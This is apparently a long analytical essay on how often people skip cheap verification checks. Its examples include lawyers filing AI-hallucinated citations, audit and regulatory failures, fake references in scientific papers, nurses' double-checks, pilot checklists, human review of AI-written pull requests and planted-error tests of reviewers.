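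Ignorance of AI hallucinations explains the errors in *Mata* but not those in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and was leading the firm's trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

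Five days after a lawyer filed a brief in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, opposing counsel reported that it contained false citations and quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had merely deleted quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the law. The corrected brief still cited one real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

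In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize his firm. The firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI and required an experienced attorney to verify AI output, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026). The lawyer, who was the firm's AI expert, did not make the required check.

Prosecutors have made similar errors. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times in a record explaining the decision to continue prosecuting a child. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called the matter unsatisfactory but held that it did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the citation arose, so we do not know whether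 AI produced it.

Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* confirms that AI produced the false citations in an earlier extradition case. The Crown Prosecution Service cited two nonexistent authorities when it opposed the appeal, and a junior barrister repeated them in a later document. Nobody identified them as false when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the junior barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The check worked once somebody made it, but several people had already handled the false citations.

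### The reasons lawyers gave

Lawyers explaining themselves to a court usually mention trust in a colleague, lack of time or trouble at home. The lawyer in *Leiske* first attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. The first local lawyer in the Nevada case described serious events in his life, and the judge expressed sympathy but did not accept them as an excuse. Pfefferkorn, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, adds heavy caseloads, health problems and caring for relatives. She notes that lawyers made mistakes for all these reasons before they had AI.

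These explanations come from people trying to avoid punishment, and some are unreliable. A lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that he had been in hospital from 2 to 8 May 2025, but he did not file the brief until 27 May. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake but did not disclose that the errors came from an AI tool. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

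Few lawyers tell a judge that checking citations was not worth their time, but a rough calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour and looking up 20 citations takes 20 minutes. The $2,500 fine in *Leiske* then equals 300 minutes of work. If each citation has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 64% of unchecked briefs will contain at least one invented case, and the fine justifies the lookups if courts catch more than about 10% of those briefs. If a better model cuts the chance to 0.5% per citation, only 9.5% of unchecked briefs will contain an invented case, and courts would have to catch about 70% of them for the fine to justify the lookups.

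A lawyer risks more than the fine, however. Among 50 consecutive entries in Charlotin's database, covering decisions from 31 March to 8 April 2026, 15 involve lawyers. Two faced penalties of more than $35,000, and a court disqualified a third and denied that lawyer payment for their work. Most of the rest had so far received a warning, an admonishment or an order to explain themselves. Lawyers may also lose clients when a court publishes their mistake. Losses this large make 20 minutes of lookups worthwhile even when the model is fairly reliable, so many of these lawyers probably underestimated the risk or assumed somebody else had checked.

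### Fewer invented cases, but harder errors

Robert reports that Charlotin largely attributes the decline during 2026 to better AI models and tools. He had already written, in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), that the tools have become much better at avoiding hallucinated legal material. If that explanation is right, the decline is not evidence that lawyers check more, because fewer invented cases would reach the courts even if lawyers looked up as many citations as before, or somewhat fewer.

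Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the rate of legal hallucinations did not fall steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 6.57%, a statistically significant increase. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, however, and the newest models may do better. Lee expected in early 2025 that better technology would soon make the problem insignificant, but by October 2026 he had concluded that he was wrong.

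Lawyers may also have become more careful after three years of publicity, or courts may have stopped writing about an offence that no longer surprises them. Charlotin includes a case only if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing, so his count omits cases where the judge ignores a false citation without comment. To separate these explanations, we would need to know the error rate in drafts before anyone checked them.

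Subtler errors may be replacing invented cases. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lookup finds none of these errors, and it also misses a real case cited for something it does not contain, as in *Leiske*. Catching that requires reading the case carefully, which might take half an hour instead of a minute.

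Most decisions in spring 2026 still involved fabricated cases. Of the same 50 entries in Charlotin's database, 40 list at least one fabricated case, and the other 10 list either only other problems, such as false quotations, or no problems.

That is a snapshot, so it cannot show a trend. If invented cases become rarer and subtler errors stay as common as they are now, the subtler errors will make up a growing share of the total. They are also harder for courts to notice, so a count of decisions will understate how common they are.

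### Skipped checks without generative AI

Reviewers skipped cheap checks long before they had chatbots to rely on, sometimes with far more at stake than a legal brief.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after failing to account for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trustee accounts in Asia. An auditor can check a bank balance by writing to the bank and waiting for a reply, which is a routine step. The Financial Times reported that month that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had gone more than three years without directly asking a Singapore bank to confirm balances of up to €1 billion, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money by 2020 said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were false.

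EY said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, which is true, but writing directly to the bank protects auditors against documents forged by a client. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for breaches of duty and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients of public interest, such as listed companies. Skipping the letter saved the auditors very little work. They may have gained more by avoiding a confrontation with a client that paid their fees, although this motive is a guess.

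Bernard Madoff told his investors about trades he had never made, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had no client to please, never verified them with an independent third party. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff could have asked the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for American brokers, what was in Madoff's account. On one day in 2005, a single fund's account with Madoff supposedly held about $2.5 billion in shares, while his account at the depository held less than $18 million.

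One team of examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for Madoff's trading data but never sent it because, they said, the reply would have taken too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository. They did not call the depository, although Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected them to do so and expose him within days. The inspector general found no evidence of bribery or improper influence, so the staff seem to have gained only time. They bore almost none of the loss, which fell on Madoff's investors.

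In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, reviewers were supposed to read what they signed. To foreclose through the courts, a mortgage company in many states had to file a sworn statement of the debt by somebody with personal knowledge of the facts. An employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would have left about one minute for each if he did nothing else in a full-time job. Reading a statement and comparing it with the loan file would have taken longer than that, but much less time than the court case it supported.

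The employee kept up with his workload, and his employer avoided hiring more people to read the documents. Federal bank regulators reviewed 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 loan files. They reported in 2011 that signers had sworn to facts they did not know and that staffing was inadequate. They also found that the borrowers in their sample were seriously behind on their payments and that the companies generally had the documents they needed to foreclose. The companies' claims were therefore usually right, which may have helped the habit last. The sample was too narrow to rule out wrongful foreclosures elsewhere.

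The health insurer Cigna provides the closest thing to a measured check rate. Its software flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

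Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can have read only a small share of the files. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. A wrong denial costs the insurer little unless the patient appeals, and Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to do so. Many of the wrong denials saved the reviewer's employer money, unlike the errors in the single-reviewer model, so better-trained doctors would not have solved the problem.

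### How common are skipped checks?

We hear about these cases because somebody discovered an error. The reports don't include lawyers who never look up citations but happen to cite only real cases, or lawyers who look up every citation and remove the fakes. UNC Law Library similarly says of court filings that we see only the cases where somebody got caught and the court reported it.

Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. His database held about 720 American federal cases in June 2026, after three years of reports. That is a small number compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025, according to Princeton CITP. Even if courts missed nine in ten filings with hallucinations, only a small fraction of lawsuits would be affected.

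But the small number of cases in Charlotin's count does not imply that lawyers nearly always check. Suppose 10,000 briefs drafted with AI contain an invented case. If lawyers properly check 99% of these drafts and courts notice half of the fakes that get through, the courts will report 50. They will also report 50 if lawyers properly check only half of the drafts and courts notice 1% of the fakes that get through.

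Searching a reviewer's other work gives a little evidence about whether they usually check. Legal Futures reports that after the extradition case, managers at the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 78 other cases the lawyer had handled and found no similar errors. The lawyer may have checked the citations in all of them, used AI rarely, or been lucky. Finding no errors in 78 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to nearly 4%.

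Investigators also look hardest at disasters, so the Wirecard and Madoff cases are a poor guide to the average audit or inspection. Auditors routinely ask banks to confirm their clients' balances, and these checks don't make the news when the balance is correct. To estimate how often reviewers check, researchers have to examine work that nobody has complained about.

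## Field counts of checks made and missed

Scientific papers are a good place to look for such work. Anyone can find out whether a cited work exists by searching for its title, so researchers can count hallucinated citations across millions of papers, including those that no reader has complained about.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for journal review. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

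The papers cite 44 works each on average. Checking them by hand, at a minute each, would take about 45 minutes, far less time than writing the paper. Software can do most of the checking, because publishers' databases hold the correct details of nearly every published work. Authors who let a model write their references have good reason to use it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write references for 931 real papers, and only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. When the models revised their entries against database records, this rose to 78.3%.

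Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. A small language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully and repeating the search cut this to 1.54%. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if they found a clear match there or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

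Some references to real works still fail all these searches, because the title is garbled or no database lists the work. The share of references that failed was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It rose from 2023, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treat the level before 2023 as the normal failure rate and attribute only the rise above it to hallucination. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

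That figure is an estimate of how many references are fake. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 140 do now. The estimate would be the excess of 40, but the method cannot identify which of the 140 are fake.

The estimate would be too high if ordinary failures became more common after 2022, for instance if authors cited more works that databases don't cover. But the excess is larger in fields and papers whose wording shows more signs of AI writing, which a change in database coverage would not easily explain. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out references that pair a real title with false details, and a fake that several papers have copied could pass the Google Scholar step. Zhao and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

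Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if many authors accept a model's suggestions without looking up every one.

The audit does not give a check rate, though, because nobody knows how many suggestions authors looked up and rejected. The number of unchecked suggestions implied by the 0.39% on arXiv depends on how often models invent references. If they invent one in five, near the bottom of the range in the experiments Zhao and colleagues cite, then unchecked suggestions make up about 2% of all references. If they invent one in fifty, the share is nearly 20%. A low rate of fakes can therefore mean either that authors check carefully or that they rely on a fairly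 accurate model without checking.

Papers with more authors have lower rates of hallucinated citations. Under the verifier's dilemma, the rate would rise with the number of authors if co-authors left the lookups to one another. But large teams differ from small ones in other ways, such as experience. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with hallucinated citations had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers.

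### Moderators, journals and conference reviewers

Volunteers and staff at arXiv screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues compared the posted papers with 30,981 that moderators had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed moderation. Rejected papers had several times the rate of nonexistent citations found in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so they were not skipping an assigned check. They stopped about a fifth of these citations, probably while rejecting papers for other faults.

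Journals had more opportunity to find hallucinated citations. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and found 85.3% of the hallucinated citations still in the published versions. Authors, referees and editors had together removed about 15%, some perhaps only because the authors cut the passage containing them.

Journals may do somewhat better than this figure suggests. A preprint that a journal rejected because of its fake references would not be in the sample unless another journal published it. Some references counted as fake may also be real works that the search failed to match, and these would rightly remain in the published version. We also do not know whether these journals had told anybody to look up the references.

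Conference reviewers also let fake references through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Its software flagged references that it could not find, and its staff then examined each one. They judged that 100 were probably fake. These appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

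Leike estimates that a NeurIPS review takes three hours. Looking up 44 references by hand would add about a quarter to that time, so a reviewer might reasonably look up only a few. If one of the 44 is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has an 11% chance of finding it, and four reviewers who each do so have a 38% chance between them. Some reviewers may therefore have looked up references in the 53 papers, but these papers show that four expert readers are no substitute for one complete lookup.

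In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in about 300 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. They suggest that reviewers lacked time to verify citations. They mostly examined accepted papers, because conferences seldom release rejected ones. Their data, like GPTZero's, would therefore not include papers rejected because a reviewer found a fake reference.

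### Copied misprints

Authors were careless with references long before they had language models. In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated in *Read before you cite!* that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

They inferred this from misprints. An author can get the volume, page or year of a reference wrong in about 10,000 ways, so two authors will hardly ever make the same slip by chance. If the same misprint appears in many papers, most of their authors probably copied it from someone else's reference list.

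One well-known paper had 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, so 45 authors had made a new one and the other 151 had copied, an average of 3.4 copies per distinct misprint. If authors copy correct references equally often, the share of references written from the paper itself is 1 / (1 + 3.4), or about 23%, which is close to the published estimate.

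An early version of the argument assumed that everyone who made a new misprint had read the paper. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury consider it more reasonable to assume that people who copy references are as likely to make new misprints as people who read the paper. The calculation above needs only this weaker assumption.

Simkin and Roychowdhury themselves mention the most serious objection, which is that an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from another list because copying is quicker than typing. A copied misprint shows only that the author did not compare the reference with the paper's first page, a check that takes seconds once the paper is at hand. The 20% is therefore better evidence of how people write references than of how much they read.

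Other estimates vary widely. Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss several in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. Broadus looked at papers that might have taken a faulty reference from a renowned book and found that 23% repeated the book's error. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that many of the remaining papers may have copied from a third source, which Broadus could not detect. Hoerman and Nowicke put the copied share at six out of seven, but seven papers are too few to settle the matter. Famous papers may also attract more copying than ordinary ones, so a correct figure for one famous paper might not hold for science in general.

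### A second nurse at the bedside

To tell skipped checks from failed ones, somebody has to watch the reviewers work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses.

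The observers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse reaches a conclusion without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

| What happened when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
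| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The check rate is 93.5% if any completed second check counts and 1.0% if only independent ones count. The primed checks were not quick. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors. Where policy required the second check, the odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that received it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where the check was optional, nurses made it for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more attentively when they have chosen to, or more careful nurses may choose to check more often.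 Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

The study also provides little evidence of how well independent checking works, because it included only 36 independent checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, had made a similar point about an earlier review of the research. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended using independent checks judiciously.

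*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, reports nurses' reasons for priming. They were short of staff and time, and they often knew both the medicine and the patient. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The single reviewer in the earlier model reasons the same way, skipping a check when errors seem rare enough.

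*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers in different studies have seen nurses make anywhere from about 50% to almost 100% of required double-checks, so one hospital may not be typical. The rates vary partly because the studies define a double-check differently. Nurses may check more when they are being watched, so the true rates could be lower.

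### Checklists in the cockpit

Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence that people can make nearly all of their quick checks. Before and during a flight, one pilot reads out checklist items and the other looks at each switch or instrument and answers aloud. Most of these checks take a few seconds. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report what Berman, an airline pilot, saw from the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines.

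Berman recorded every departure from procedure, however minor, and counted 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 involved flying and operating the aircraft. But pilots have many opportunities to depart from procedure. At one airline, a crew works through 197 checklist items, and a pilot can get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviate on probably well under 1% of opportunities. Measured per item, the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is about 1.6% of a 197-item list.

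Some deviations were skipped checks that looked completed. In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or gave the correct response when the item was set wrongly. One first officer did not look up from the checklist card to verify switches on the overhead panel. In another 113 cases, a pilot omitted a required verification, such as confirming a new altitude that the other pilot had entered.

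Crews caught 18% of all deviations. They caught about half of the cases in which a pilot had set up the aircraft's systems wrongly (32 of 62), but only one of the 113 omitted verifications. A skipped check, unlike a wrong setting, leaves nothing on the panel for the crew to see. Captains were more than twice as likely to point out a first officer's deviation as first officers were to point out a captain's (28% against 12%). Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were reluctant to correct a superior.

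Crews did not always act on a problem they had noticed. On eight flights, the crew continued to land although the approach was still unstable at the point where the airline's rules required them to abandon it. All eight approaches became stable before touchdown, but one aircraft landed too far along the runway.

Most deviations do no harm, which makes it easy for habits to slip. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. But in 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during their preflight procedures and again on two later checklists. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

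Dismukes and Berman had only one observer on each flight, so nobody could test how consistently he recorded deviations. He used the direction of the pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at an instrument, and the crews knew he was there. Even so, a checklist deviation rate of a percent or two is a far better record than the hospital wards' rate of independent checks. Pilots hear each other make the check, train for it repeatedly, and share the consequences of an error with their passengers. We can't tell from the study which of these matters most.

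### Who reviews AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it into the main code. Many pull requests now come from AI agents. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, keeps a public record of who commented on or approved each one.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced pull requests in 2,860 projects that used both human and AI authors. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for pull requests written by people. Projects that merged some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which may mean that they saved their attention for riskier changes.

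*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% showed any human participation.

The two studies count different things. Duma and colleagues include pull requests that were never merged, which need less checking because the changes never enter the software. Many pull requests are never merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI agents and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Duma and colleagues also cannot detect a review when a maintainer reads the code and merges it without comment. When they compare work by agents and by people in the same projects, the difference in human participation almost disappears.

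| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged without human review, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% | Agarwal, Miller and colleagues |
| Merged without human review, average project over the whole period | 34.5% | 30.5% | Agarwal, Miller and colleagues |
| Merged after review by somebody other than the author, average project | 25.4% | 48.0% | Agarwal, Miller and colleagues |
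| Any visible human participation, merged or not, same projects | 30.1% | 30.8% | Duma and colleagues |

The third row depends on who counts as the author. In the average project, 40% of agents' merged pull requests had only one human reviewer, the developer who had set the agent to work. That developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. In the second case, agent-written code gets about half as much independent review as other code. The developer did not write the code and may find errors that its author would miss, but they also want the task finished and have already decided to trust the agent with it.

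Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. It found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points from the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to the tenth where they had the most, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise of 14.9 points across levels of experience, but only 6.1 points when it compares early reviews with late ones, and calls its overall results mixed.

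This is consistent with the fall in unreviewed merges, because a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely. But neither habituation study measured errors, so reviewers may have learned which agents and tasks they could trust. Nor do any of these studies record how long a proper review would have taken. A large change may take hours to review properly, in which case the review is not a low-effort check.

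### What people say they check

Survey results are more reassuring. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had run into unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verify what AI tells them, compared with 80.8% of the others.

In a 2025 survey reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), researchers were asked to describe one occasion when they had used AI for programming and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Of 506 usable accounts, 470 (93%) included at least one way of judging the result. Running the code was the most common, appearing in 53% of accounts. Reading the code appeared in only 19%, using an automated test suite in 3% and asking a colleague in 2%.

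Running a program takes seconds and exposes code that crashes, but it is much less useful for catching code that finishes and gives a wrong number, unless the researcher knows roughly what the answer should be. One respondent, who usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, admitted to "frequently running untested code". The percentages may be too low, because people leave things out of short answers, or too high, because the question assumed that respondents had evaluated the output.

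None of these studies compares what people say with what the same people do, so we cannot calculate how much they exaggerate. The closest comparison is between studies of two different groups of nurses. The cancer nurses surveyed in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* believed strongly in double-checking and were confident that they did it well. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses elsewhere and found that they almost never made an independent check.

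The cancer nurses may have been honest. Nurses in the observed hospital could truthfully have told a survey that a colleague double-checked 93.5% of the doses for which policy required it. Survey questions have to cover what the second nurse knew before checking, or what a programmer did besides running the code. Asking people how sure they are would not help much, because O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable relation to which checks they described, or how many.

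## Planted errors given to working reviewers

Surveys and most field counts don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the work contained before review. Researchers can measure one by inserting a known mistake into real or realistic work, letting the normal review run, and counting how many reviewers report the mistake.

The method works best when reviewers don't know they are being tested and would certainly recognise the error if they looked at it. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, an editor can disguise a doctored paper as an ordinary submission, but cannot be sure that every referee knows enough statistics to see the error.

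### Flawed papers sent to journal referees

*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998) reports a test of all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The researchers sent them a manuscript about a fictitious trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors and a quarter of the minor ones. 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, although they only had to compare the two.

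In a study reported in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 people in the journal's database of reviewers. The typical reviewer among the 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Four of the five groups knew that they were in a study. The fifth received the paper in the journal's usual way, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. This is some evidence that reviewers do not score badly merely because they know the exercise is artificial, although with about 44 replies per group the trial could have missed a modest difference.

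The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers who were each sent up to three papers over several months. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Part of that rise may come from weaker reviewers dropping out, because those who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who carried on.

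| Experiment | Reviewers who replied or took part | Serious errors planted | Typical number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 (mean) |
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 221 | 8 | 2 (median) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 | 2.58 (mean) |

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later meta-analysis, reports that a review in the *BMJ* trial took just under two hours, far less time than it takes to run a clinical trial and write it up. But spotting a flaw in a trial's design requires training in research methods, so some of the reviewers may have been unable to make every check, however hard they tried.

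The counts also make referees look somewhat worse than they are. A referee who has found three fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop reading. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) acknowledge in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that some reviewers may have done this. But this cannot explain the low counts among referees who did not recommend rejection, who found fewer errors. In the migraine experiment, the 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. In the *BMJ* trial, the most commonly noticed error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

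A journal can also use several referees. If each independently finds 29% of the major errors, two will find about half between them and four will find about three-quarters. They will do worse if they tend to notice the same errors, which seems likely when one error is much easier to see than the rest.

The *BMJ* trial was mainly a test of training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. The trained reviewers did not take significantly longer, so they had probably learned where to look. By the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted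 for earlier performance. The meta-analysis pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, although its estimate was imprecise.

### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners look for rare, dangerous objects among millions of harmless ones, and each search takes a few minutes at most. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al., ABC News, June 2015) reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Its sources were officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

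The government published much less. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), describes tests of body scanners, their software and the staff who used them, but withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and all the results. In his testimony that November, *TSA: Security Gaps*, the inspector general, John Roth (2015), called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports tested. ABC had written of "dozens" of airports, so its sources were wrong about at least one detail. The leaked figure of 67 out of 70 is therefore plausible but not established.

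Officials had previously argued that such tests were unfairly hard. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints, told Congress that its own undercover testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That argument is weaker for the 2015 tests, because Roth testified that auditors without special knowledge or training carried them out.

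The tests covered the whole checkpoint, and Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error. So even if the leaked figure is right, it does not mean that screeners were careless 67 times. If a scanner raises no alarm, the officer has nothing to follow up. In one test that Fishel and colleagues describe, an alarm did sound and officers made the check, searching the investigator by hand, but they missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

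Peter Neffenger (2015), who had recently taken over the TSA, told a Senate subcommittee that officers showed in their annual evaluations that they could screen well. He blamed complicated procedures and the limits of the equipment, among other things, but especially the agency's concern with short queues. Managers measured waiting times, and officers felt pressure to clear passengers quickly, "at the risk of not diligently resolving alarms". If he was right, the officers could have caught more than they did. But an officer may perform much better in an evaluation than on an ordinary shift, and an agency head has reason to defend his staff.

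The inspector general ran covert tests again two years later. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found weaknesses in both staff performance and equipment. The results were classified, but International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports that a source told ABC the failure rate was about 80%. We can't tell whether screening had improved without knowing how hard each set of tests was.

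### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it first shows the user the proposed command and waits for them to approve or refuse it. Reading a short command takes seconds, and a bad one can delete a database or publish a password, so this is close to an ideal quick check for anyone who understands the command.

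In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a planted-error test of permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the test. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

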